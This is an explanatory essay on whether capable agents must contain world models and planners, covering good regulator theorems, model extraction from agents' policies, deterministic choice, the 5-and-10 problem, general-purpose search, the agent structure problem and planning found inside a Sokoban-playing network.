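In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary vehicles that control their movement surprisingly well with very few parts. One has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, with each sensor wired to the motor on the opposite side. The more light a sensor receives, the faster that motor runs. If a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the vehicle turns left towards the lamp. If the wires don't cross, the same parts turn the vehicle away. The vehicle has no memory, and no part of it represents the position of the lamp.

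The roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that got around using layers of simple reactions. In 1991 he argued that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look at it again whenever it needs to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) accept that later programs trained without an explicit model have largely supported his view, but add that researchers keep finding signs that such programs learn implicit models.

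The vehicle is consistent with the doctrine that every good regulator is a model if "model" is defined weakly enough. A theorem from 2025 makes this precise.

### A model for every regulator

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, begin with an agent and an environment that affect each other in steps. An observer chooses a good set, which contains every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. A regulating set is a non-empty subset of the good set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. If a regulating set exists, the agent is a good regulator, at least when the agent and environment start in that set.

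For example, a thermostat might have two states, on and off. Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then switches off at 21 °C, switches on at 19 °C, and otherwise stays as it is. The good set contains every combination of thermostat state and temperature from 19 to 21 °C. One regulating set contains "on at 19", "on at 20", "off at 21" and "off at 20", because each leads to the next and the last leads back to the first.

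Virgo and colleagues read beliefs directly from the regulating set. An agent in a given state "believes" that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. When the thermostat is on, it believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. This is another interpretation map, but it assigns each agent state a list of possibilities without probabilities, which is simpler than a Bayesian belief.

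The beliefs also change as they should. Suppose the thermostat is on. A reasoner who believed "19 or 20" would expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. If the sensor does not report 21, the temperature must be 20. The thermostat stays on and its new belief is "19 or 20", which is less precise than it could be but still correct. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting. If the sensor reports 21, the thermostat switches off and believes "20 or 21", which is also correct.

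Every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. The agent and environment never leave the regulating set, so the environment's next state is always among those paired with the agent's next state. The result needs none of the special assumptions behind the internal model principle. It also applies to an organism that regulates only itself, so an animal that keeps its own temperature steady can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings.

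The theorem applies so widely because it allows trivial models. One can say that a doorstop, which has only one state, believes the door is in one of the positions that count as success, but nothing ever changes that belief. A bowl that keeps a ball near the bottom has the same sort of belief about the ball. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues mention a detective whose beliefs change as evidence rules out suspects. They place many systems, including those like Braitenberg's vehicles, in between.

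Conant and Ashby concluded that designers should start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this advice, since a designer who needs a doorstop can just make a wedge. They also accept that the beliefs attributed to a system depend on an observer's choice of agent, good set and regulating set. The more useful question is therefore which tasks require a system to have a nontrivial model. One answer is coping with many different goals.

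### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues study agents that receive a goal and act on it. They assume the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, the probabilities governing the environment never change, and every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

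The theorem also applies to imperfect agents. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. Richens and colleagues bound it with a failure rate, δ. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time.

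Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of every such *P* from the agent's policy alone, and that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens on 70 per cent of pushes. Its goal is to push the door ten times, coming back to it after each push, and have it open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these alternatives, so that move works like a bet on how often the door will open.

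When *r* is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a 65 per cent chance of success. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62 per cent chance. A perfect agent therefore switches bets when *r* reaches 7, and dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. The robot's first move for each value of *r* is enough to make this estimate, so nobody has to watch it push the door.

The method has limited precision. A door that opens 65 per cent of the time would also make the robot switch at 7, so telling the two doors apart would take more attempts. An imperfect agent also makes the switching point less exact. If δ is 0.4, the robot may still bet on "more than 7", because a 38 per cent chance of success is more than 60 per cent of the best available chance. It could then switch at 8, which would make the door seem easier to open than it is.

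For an event with even odds (*P* = 0.5), when *n* = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, so the estimate lies between 0.43 and 0.57. If δ is 0.5, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, and the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. So the estimate is nearly as precise for an agent with only half the best possible chance of success. Even with a δ of 0.99, the bound is again about 0.07 if the guarantee holds for goals of depth 10,001.

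For rare events, the bound can exceed *P*. If *P* is one in a thousand, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times *P*, so the agent could be wrong about whether the event can happen at all.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. A simpler version of the extraction method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed low. This suggests that the method can work even when an agent doesn't meet the theorem's strict condition on every goal,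 at least in small environments.

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is perfect at achieving goals immediately after its first action but has no competence beyond that, its policy need not reveal anything about the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. To open a door in one move, an agent has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not whether pushing works 51 or 99 per cent of the time. Similarly, a thermostat's design only has to reflect the fact that heating warms the room.

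### Changing the environment instead of the goal

An agent may face new conditions as well as new goals. Levine explains a theorem about new conditions that Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved. The theorem assumes that the agent's utility is known and that an experimenter intervenes on the environment, tells the agent about each intervention and observes how it responds. If the agent's regret stays low under all the interventions, its choices determine an approximate causal model of whatever affects its utility. If its regret is zero, the choices almost always determine the model exactly.

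The method is again to find the point where the agent switches. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments without knowing which of two types a patient is. In this invented example, treatment A cures 90 per cent of the first type and 30 per cent of the second, and treatment B cures 60 per cent of both. The experimenter varies the share of patients of the first type. A doctor who knows the cure rates chooses B until that share reaches half, then switches to A. The switching point gives one equation that the cure rates must satisfy, and other interventions give more.

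Levine's thermostat chills a room when someone connects it to an air conditioner. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of which mechanism does what. The theorem assumes that the agent can keep succeeding after such changes, which is a demanding requirement, and it covers only decisions that do not alter the other variables that affect the score.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in one environment. The probabilities of the next state are enough to plan for any goal, but they do not generally show which of two quantities that change together causes the other, which someone intervening on one of them would need to know.

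### Randomness, hidden states and memory

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see the whole state of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows for both, and requires low regret only on average across a set of tests. The argument depends on how much regret a bad bet adds. Suppose one bet wins 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. An agent that picks the worse bet one time in ten wins 70 per cent of the time, so its regret is 1 − 0.70/0.75, or about 7 per cent. An agent with low regret therefore can't often pick the worse bet when the odds clearly differ, though it can pick either when they are nearly equal.

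This also shows when an agent needs a memory. Suppose a bird saw food go into either the left or the right tree, and the two trees now look the same. Betting on the left tree wins 90 per cent of the time after one history, and betting on the right tree wins 90 per cent of the time after the other. If nothing in the bird distinguishes the two histories, it has to bet the same way after both, so it wins half the time on average and its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 per cent. A bird with low regret must therefore retain something that distinguishes the two histories.

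Simple bets show which distinctions an agent makes, but not the probabilities behind them. An agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 60 or 90 per cent. To tell these apart, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds until the agent switches. Even these probabilities leave out some of what one might want from a causal model. For example, if each of two treatments cures half of all patients, the probabilities don't show whether both would cure the same patients.

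Nayebi's results also depend on which tests are used. An agent need not distinguish two situations if no test requires it to treat them differently. This makes the theorem more plausible for animals, which could have good models of what matters to them and no models of anything else.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, still requires the agent to do well on every goal but lets it choose at random. The failure rate, δ, must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between two opposite bets always has at least half the best chance of winning, and nothing can be learned from its choices. For an event with even odds and 100 attempts, his bound on the error is about 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.12 for one with a δ of 0.4. He also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as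 a run of successes of one length or a run of failures of another.

Cifuentes extends the result to environments where the agent can't see the state, even if every state looks the same. He explains that this is possible because his goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. After making its bet, the agent can wander at random until it has made all the attempts, and it may succeed without ever knowing it. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to win. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could see nothing would not need to know anything about the hidden world. The theorem therefore shows less about perception than the paper's title suggests, and Nayebi's tests, which concern future observations, are a better guide to what a creature with limited senses must know.

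### Information without a place to find it

A mouse that runs left may want the cheese or hate it. These theorems avoid that ambiguity because Richens and colleagues give the agent its goals and check that it achieves them. The theorems also recover facts about the real environment, whereas older theorems show only that an agent acts as if it had certain beliefs. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes.

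But recovering a model from an agent's choices does not show that any part of the agent contains it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Levine makes the same point about the causal theorem. Nayebi does not tie "memory" to a particular part of the agent either, since he defines it as whatever summary of the past is enough to determine the agent's choices.

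A lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner does, although it would never predict anything. It would satisfy the theorem because eleven of its rows, one for each value of *r* from 0 to 10, would show how often the door opens. Whoever filled in the rows presumably needed a model of the door, and the table stores the results of that person's predictions but cannot make new ones.

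Suppose a planner stores the door's probability of opening as a number, and gives the same answer as the table to every either-or question. Someone then oils the hinges, and the door opens 90 per cent of the time. Changing that one number corrects the planner's choices for every goal that involves the door. In the table, someone would have to find and rewrite each affected row separately.

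## How a mechanism that obeys physical law can choose

A planner, unlike a lookup table, acts on predictions, so its behaviour seems to depend on events that haven't happened yet. The homing torpedo only had to respond to where the ship was at the time, but a planner can work towards something that doesn't exist yet and so sends no signals.

### A prediction that acts in the present

Suppose a delivery robot has to get a parcel across a river by five o'clock. Its program has four steps:

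1. List the available actions, which are to take the bridge, the ferry or the tunnel.
2. Use the world model to predict the result of each action.
3. Score each result. A delivery on time is worth 10 points, and the robot subtracts the energy it would use.
4. Take the action with the highest score.

| Route | Chance of arriving on time | Energy cost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 90% | 4 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
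| Ferry | 60% | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Tunnel | 100% | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

The robot drives to the bridge, even if the bridge closed an hour ago and the robot's map doesn't show the closure. In that case the delivery over the bridge never happens, so it can't have caused the robot to drive there. The cause is the figure of 90 per cent in the robot's memory. If someone changes that figure to 70 per cent, the bridge's score drops to 3 and the robot heads for the ferry, although nothing about the river has changed.

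Every step of the program is ordinary physical causation. Stored numbers determine the scores, and the scores determine the signals to the motors. The program has the form of Garrabrant's (A → B) → A, where the world model is the input A → B. The bacterium has no such model, so it has to try out headings by swimming. A stored prediction could also explain why the salmon swims to a home stream that has dried up, if the fish carries some trace of the stream.

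### What "could" means for a deterministic planner

With the same numbers in memory, the robot will choose the bridge every time. But the first step of its program lists the ferry as an available action, and it isn't obvious in what sense the robot could have taken the ferry.

Yudkowsky's answer, in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), starts from one of the oldest kinds of planning program. The program begins with the present situation and collects every situation it can find a route to. If it starts in San Jose and has a route to San Francisco and another from there to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley "reachable". It has to give its own basic actions this label automatically, or the search could not begin. Yudkowsky thinks the human brain keeps similar labels, and that when an action has one, we feel that we could do it.

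On this view, "could" describes the planner's map, not the world by itself. We can check whether there are three apples on a table, but no arrangement of particles corresponds to "there could have been four". The planner needs the label "could" because it must work out what would follow from each possible output before it can return one. Until the search finishes, it has not determined which output it will return. The computer scientist John McCarthy held a similar view. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes a deterministic mechanism that uses a non-deterministic theory to generate its choices.

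Yudkowsky accepts the odd-sounding consequence that a person could jump off a cliff even though it is physically impossible that he will. The person could jump in the sense that he would if he wanted to, but he would never choose to. Random physics would not give him more control, because a random decision would not follow from his reasons.

Yudkowsky goes too far when he says nobody can write a decision algorithm that directly outputs the only action it can output. A lookup table does this once something else has filled in its rows.

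One reader compared a person deliberating to a child who thinks he is playing a video game that is really on autoplay. Another replied that the child's button presses have no effect on the game, whereas what happens in a person's brain determines what the person does. This is a good answer to the worry that deliberation is useless, but it doesn't answer the objection that Yudkowsky has explained why planners believe they have options without showing that they do.

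Applied to the robot, his phrase "if I wanted" means that if the program had returned "ferry", the robot would have crossed by ferry. This is false if the ferry sank that morning, whatever the robot's map shows. An option therefore requires a working connection between the program's output and the result, as well as a belief.

### Options at the level of the agent

List (2011), who defends free will as a higher-level phenomenon, thinks this kind of "could" is too easy to satisfy. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, he imagines someone whose obsession makes him psychologically incapable of trying to do anything else. It may still be true that this person would succeed if he tried, but most people would say he can't do otherwise. List therefore requires that the agent be able to act differently, without any "if".

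List uses coarse-graining to argue that an agent can have alternatives even if physical law is deterministic. Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee, and eight detailed states of her brain and surroundings all fit the same description of her as an agent, with the same beliefs and wants. Under deterministic law, each state has only one future. Five lead to coffee and three to tea, so the description is compatible with both drinks. List counts an action as possible for an agent if at least one physical history that fits the agent-level description of the agent's history so far leads to that action. He adds that our best explanations of human behaviour take for granted that people have alternatives.

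A system can indeed be deterministic when described in full detail but not when described in summary. But the same is true of a tossed coin if we leave out its exact speed and spin. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, accepts that random branching isn't enough and that an agent needs branches among which it can choose, so branching alone can't explain what choosing is.

The delivery robot is a harder case for List. A description of it as an agent would naturally include its predictions and scores, and only one action follows from those. If its options must be open at that level, the robot has none, even though it chooses explicitly. List could reply that the robot lacks free will. He acknowledges that scientific developments could also force him to give up his view that human beings have it.

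Other critics deny that an agent's alternatives are so independent of the physics. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) argues that physical determinism does rule out alternatives for the agent, using a probabilistic model built on assumptions that he says List must accept. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* presents a case in which physical details affect what is possible for an agent.

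List is mainly concerned with the freedom that moral responsibility requires. Yudkowsky's account seems sufficient to explain how a mechanism chooses, and it can also distinguish the robot from the obsessive. The robot switches to the ferry when the bridge's prospects get worse, whereas the obsessive does the same thing whatever the consequences. Both actions are determined, but only the robot's depends on comparing the options.

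### Taking five dollars instead of ten

We can easily say what would have happened if the robot's program had returned "ferry", by imagining a different output and leaving the river as it is. The robot's model works the same way, because it covers the river and the routes but not the robot's program. A more complete model would include the planner itself, and the planner might then be able to work out what it was going to do.

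This causes trouble even in simple probability. The expected result of an action is usually calculated by assuming that the agent takes it:

P(result | action) = P(result and action) / P(action).

If the agent is certain it won't take the action, both quantities on the right are zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined.

The result can be worse for agents that reason by proof. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program that pays it, which hands over whichever note the agent takes. The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

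The argument relies on two facts about logic. First, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so "if Paris is in Japan, then 2 + 2 = 5" counts as true. Second, Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Here P is the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of this kind. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
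3. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and an "if" statement with a false first part is true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can establish this by studying the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This statement is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, and the agent never finds out what the $10 would have paid because it never takes it.

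They use the banknote example to show that we lack a good account of what an agent compares when it compares actions, even when it knows everything else about the world. They do not expect future machines to get stuck over banknotes.

### Fixes and their costs

One could suspect that the example is rigged. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent programmed to act only on a proof of one particular statement isn't really trying to get the most money. The agent described above considers several statements, but it treats the notes differently, because it needs a proof to take the $5 and takes the $10 by default.

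A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both notes pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better note. With programs this simple, it gets the $10. But Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, pointed out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that this depends on the genuine proof being short. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed to.) If the payment program does a long calculation before paying the $10, the genuine proof has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out because it concerns a case that never happens.

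Short proofs can mislead in another way. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that gets 5 for one action. The other action gives 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 if they are not. The axioms are consistent, so the second action would give 10, but the agent takes it only if it can prove this from those axioms. Such a proof would let the axioms prove their own consistency, which Gödel showed that only inconsistent axioms can do. The agent can therefore correctly prove that if it takes the second action, the axioms are inconsistent and it gets 0, so it takes the first action and gets 5. Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a similar case, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty logic.

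Another proposal is for the agent to accept any action that is good enough. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that an agent escapes the problem if it only has to prove that its chosen action pays at least, say, $7, because it can't be wrong about the payoff of an action it actually takes. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a threshold of $4 would allow the agent to take the $5. If the agent instead has a default action and looks for something provably better, the original problem returns.

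No agent can be sure its hardware will work, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that this uncertainty does not solve the problem, because it can produce absurd comparisons. An agent that always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect a right turn to go badly for that reason alone.

A better option is to make the agent occasionally take an unexpected action and learn from the result. The agent must be unable to predict these occasions, or it could treat them as a special case. However, it learns only what happens when it acts out of character. Suppose a security guard applies for a job with an interviewer who can read the guard's program. One random theft might benefit the guard, because the interviewer can't foresee it. But the interviewer would never hire a guard who planned to steal regularly, and random thefts would not teach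 the guard this.

Vladimir Nesov devised the most thoroughly studied fix, which is to "play chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately, which would make the proved statement false. A reliable proof system doesn't prove falsehoods, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't conclude that the $10 is worth nothing by first proving that it won't take the $10.

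Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved in *UDT with Known Search Order* that a strategy of this kind is the only one that guarantees the best payoff for one class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs. He had some reservations about it, because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do, and might delete the rule if it could edit its own program. The strategy is also hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities. The version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* needs a device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, which no computer can do in general.

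The agent could also reason as we do from outside the problem, by asking what the payment program would give to any program that took the $10, rather than what follows if the agent itself takes it. Benson-Tilsen notes that this gives the right answer when the payoff depends only on the action. But it stops the agent from using logic to recognise copies of itself. Suppose two robots run the same program, and each can pay $1 to give the other $2. If each treats the other's choice as fixed, paying looks like a loss of $1, so both refuse and get nothing. But because they run the same program, they will make the same choice, and if both paid, each would gain $1.

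This last fix is the closest to how ordinary planners work, and its drawback seems acceptable wherever there are no copies or good predictors of the agent. But it requires someone to have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant say that making this separation is most of the work of solving the problem. They add that people somehow manage without a formal solution. For example, someone who is certain to take the $10 may make the odd prediction "I'd have to be blind to take the five" and still take the $10.

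### Searching for many different goals

The delivery robot considered only three actions, but ten decisions with ten options each would give ten billion plans, too many for a person to check one by one. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) argues that people rarely plan by checking every option. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it.

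His main example of how to do this efficiently is to solve an easier version of the problem first. Someone planning a trip to the grocery shop has to find time, choose a shop, have enough petrol and get the frozen food home before it melts. If free time is scarce and shops are everywhere, it makes sense to start with only the calendar. After finding a few free slots, the shopper can pick one at the end of the day because of the frozen food, and then choose a shop on the way home. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* applies the same method to planning a family visit at Christmas, starting with the plane tickets and leaving the packing for later.

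The easier version of a maze problem has no walls, so the shortest route out is a straight line. Putting the walls back can't make that route shorter. Suppose a planner has found two junctions. The first is 40 metres from the start and 30 metres from the exit in a straight line, so any route through it is at least 70 metres long. The second is 20 metres from the start and 60 from the exit, so any route through it is at least 80. The planner therefore explores beyond the first junction. If it finds a 75-metre route to the exit, it can ignore the second junction, because no route through it can be shorter.

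A planner can also rule out a whole group of plans with one argument. Yudkowsky gives the example of covering a board with dominoes. If the squares alternate between grey and yellow, every domino covers one of each, so dominoes cannot cover a board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow squares. The planner can work this out without trying any arrangement.

These shortcuts depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with road trips between most pairs of cities, and checking the calendar first helps a person with little free time plan either a holiday or a meeting. One planner can therefore use the same shortcuts for many goals. It can also use the same search on parts of a problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first search for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which it can do only because the search accepts different destinations.

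One reader asked whether the planner still has to try out options to solve each of the easier problems. Wentworth agreed that it might, but said this is manageable once the problems are small. The same reader noted that a planner must already understand a problem fairly well to know which parts to ignore, and the examples don't resolve this difficulty. Another reader thought the definition too broad because it might include a formula that finds the best straight line through any set of points, even though the formula never compares options.

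The delivery robot can pursue a new goal without a new program. If its owner wants it back at the depot by six, the new destination and deadline go into the scoring step, and its information about the bridge, the ferry and the tunnel stays the same. *E. coli* has no equivalent place to enter a goal, so making it seek a different chemical would require changing its receptors.

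## Whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure

A lookup table and a planner can take exactly the same actions, although only the planner predicts anything. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour might still imply agent-like architecture, at least with high probability or in some indirect way. Architecture, or structure, means how a system produces its actions. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of sorting programs, which return the same sorted list by different steps. The difference matters because structure determines what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

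### Where the table came from

A lookup table is the obvious counterexample to Garrabrant's idea that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. He replied that producing such a table might require something agent-like to search for it. A program that prints every possible table wouldn't remove this requirement, because someone would still have to pick out the right one. His fuller claim is that if a program behaves like an agent, there is agent-like architecture in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

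Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified, because he didn't know what "agent-like" should mean. If behaviour counts as agent-like only when only an agent-like architecture can produce it, then the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture is true by definition and useless.

The claim is easier to satisfy if we count a system's history. *Sphex* wasps repeat the same routine whenever they meet the same stimulus. One could treat a wasp as part of a larger agent that includes its ancestors and natural selection, and Garrabrant was inclined to let evolution count as agent-like. A reader pointed out that this demands little. If any information about the world counts as a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as a search, then reaching a specific outcome more or less guarantees both.

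This version may well be true, but it is little help in predicting how the wasp will behave somewhere new, because the wasp can't use natural selection when it has to act. A claim about what is inside the system would be more useful but is much harder to prove.

### Wentworth's version

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth set out the claim that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or steers more powerfully. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had earlier offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof.

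Wentworth uses "search process" to mean general-purpose search, which can turn many different goals into plans. The world model takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process. Each part has to be a module, meaning it interacts with the rest of the system only through these exchanges. In the delivery robot, the search process would take in "reach the depot by six" and output "take the ferry", and no other information would pass between it and the rest of the robot. In statistical terms, the goal and the plan form a Markov blanket around the search.

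Wentworth doesn't count a proof that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts, which rules out the original good regulator theorem. He accepts a proof in any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work for all such frameworks. For example, Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program behaves, but Wentworth doesn't accept this as a disproof because real agents and their surroundings are not arbitrary programs.

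Alex Flint, who proposed the definition of an optimizing system, suggested two counterexamples. A virus can steer a whole population towards coughing, and a computer running an automated attack can take over thousands of other machines, but neither has a world model. Other readers answered that neither steers robustly, because the virus fails once people develop a vaccine and the attack fails once someone repairs the flaw it exploits. Thane Ruthenis imagined a thermostat that could keep a room at its set temperature even while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it. Such a device would have to predict its opponents and work out how to counter attacks it had never met. Ordinary thermostats and bacteria can't do this, so they don't satisfy the claim's premise and aren't evidence against it.

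Flint's more serious objection was that a system could model the world and plan without having a separate part for each. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a rough plan and repeatedly imagines a handful of possible rivers, some with the bridge open and some with it closed. It adjusts the plan slightly to suit each river, with larger adjustments for rivers that fit its observations better. The plan should end up the same as if the robot had first worked out the probability that the bridge was open. But the robot never stores that probability, and someone reading its program would struggle to say which part was the model and which was the planner.

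Flint accepts that the entangled robot needs more computation, and he thinks it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version must separate modelling from planning. This seems the right goal. The entangled robot performs well without separate modules, so a proof would have to consider some resource, such as computation, that modules save.

He also pointed out that agent-like structure doesn't guarantee agent-like behaviour. One can write a very general program that models and plans, connect it to real sensors and motors, and find that it is too slow to do anything interesting.

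### A limit on the length of the program

Alex Altair tried to make the claim mathematical in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), after leading a team of six on the subject at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. In his version, an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values. The proposal has five steps:

1. Choose a class of environments. It must be varied, because a simple rule can master a narrow class. Following the left-hand wall, for example, solves every maze that has no loops.
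2. Choose a class of policies that includes planners, lookup tables and much else, and treat each policy as a program with a measurable length.
3. Run every policy in every environment for *t* steps and score the results.
4. Discard any policy that falls short of ideal performance by more than a margin ε, or whose program is longer than *L* bits.
5. Measure how much agent structure each remaining policy has, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent.

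Altair hopes for a result of the form

agent structure ≥ f(L, ε, t),

where *f* gets closer to 1 as the runs get longer and as the margin and the length limit shrink. Someone who knew the size of a trained network, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. The length limit can't shrink indefinitely, because a program of ten lines can't do much. It has to leave room for at least one real agent.

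The limit matters because a table can become very large. Suppose there are four possible observations and the policy runs for 20 steps. The table needs a row for each of the 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible observation sequences. If the rows are in a fixed order, the table can store only the actions. With four possible actions, that takes two bits per row, or about 2.2 trillion bits (275 gigabytes) in total. Each further step makes the table four times as long, and 40 steps would take more than a trillion trillion rows. The planner's program can stay the same length because it applies the same procedure to every history.

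A limit of a billion bits would therefore exclude the 20-step table and allow any planner with a shorter program. It would also allow a table for 14 steps, which takes only about half a billion bits, so the limit excludes tables only when the runs are long. Even then, the programs that remain wouldn't all be planners, because a short program might perform well by following a few clever rules.

Most of the terms in Altair's inequality are still undefined, including which environments and policies it covers, how to score performance, how to measure agent structure and what the function *f* is. Altair doesn't call it a conjecture, because a conjecture has to be a definite statement that is true or false. *Agent structure problem*, a page by Dovetail, the research group that developed this version, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". The group thinks that either answer would be useful. If the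 claim is true, one could estimate how agent-like an AI system is from its performance. If it is false, there can be highly capable systems that lack agent structure, and these might be safer.

### What researchers have proved so far

Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, proved a small part of the claim in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025). Suppose a closed box answers questions correctly, and we know the length of the program inside it but not how the program works. A table must contain some code for every question and every answer. With *N* questions and *N* answers, the shortest possible set of codes takes

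2N × H bits,

where *H* is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to tell them apart. If every entry is different, *H* is log₂(2*N*). A program of a million bits would then be too short to be a table once it had answered about 31,400 questions correctly.

Harwood calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. It shows that the box does something other than look up stored answers, but not that it plans, or even that it calculates the function the tester has in mind. Readers objected that most real programs are partly tables. For example, a program that squares the last digit of any whole number could find the digit by a rule and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood replied that such a program isn't just a table, because finding the last digit captures something about the function. One reader still thought it more useful to know which algorithm a box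 runs than to know that it isn't a table. That point is fair, and Altair's measure of agent structure would have to provide this information about the algorithm.

Other theorems describe what information an agent keeps and how that information is divided, but they do not show that the agent contains a search process or a separate representation of its goal. Nayebi, who showed when low regret requires memory, also proves that tests that fall into separate blocks favour agents whose information is divided in a similar way. He also proves that two agents with almost no regret, and no more information than they need, must draw the same distinctions between situations, though they may encode them differently.

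### Plans in a box-pushing game

Trained neural networks offer another way to study the question, because researchers can read every number inside them, change any of them and run the network again. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves of practice, without a built-in world model or planner.

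The network has three layers, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues first tested whether these numbers contain information about the future. They trained a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers, to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Another probe predicted the player's own movements. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed much of this information.

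When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the network began with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions also improved when the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation.

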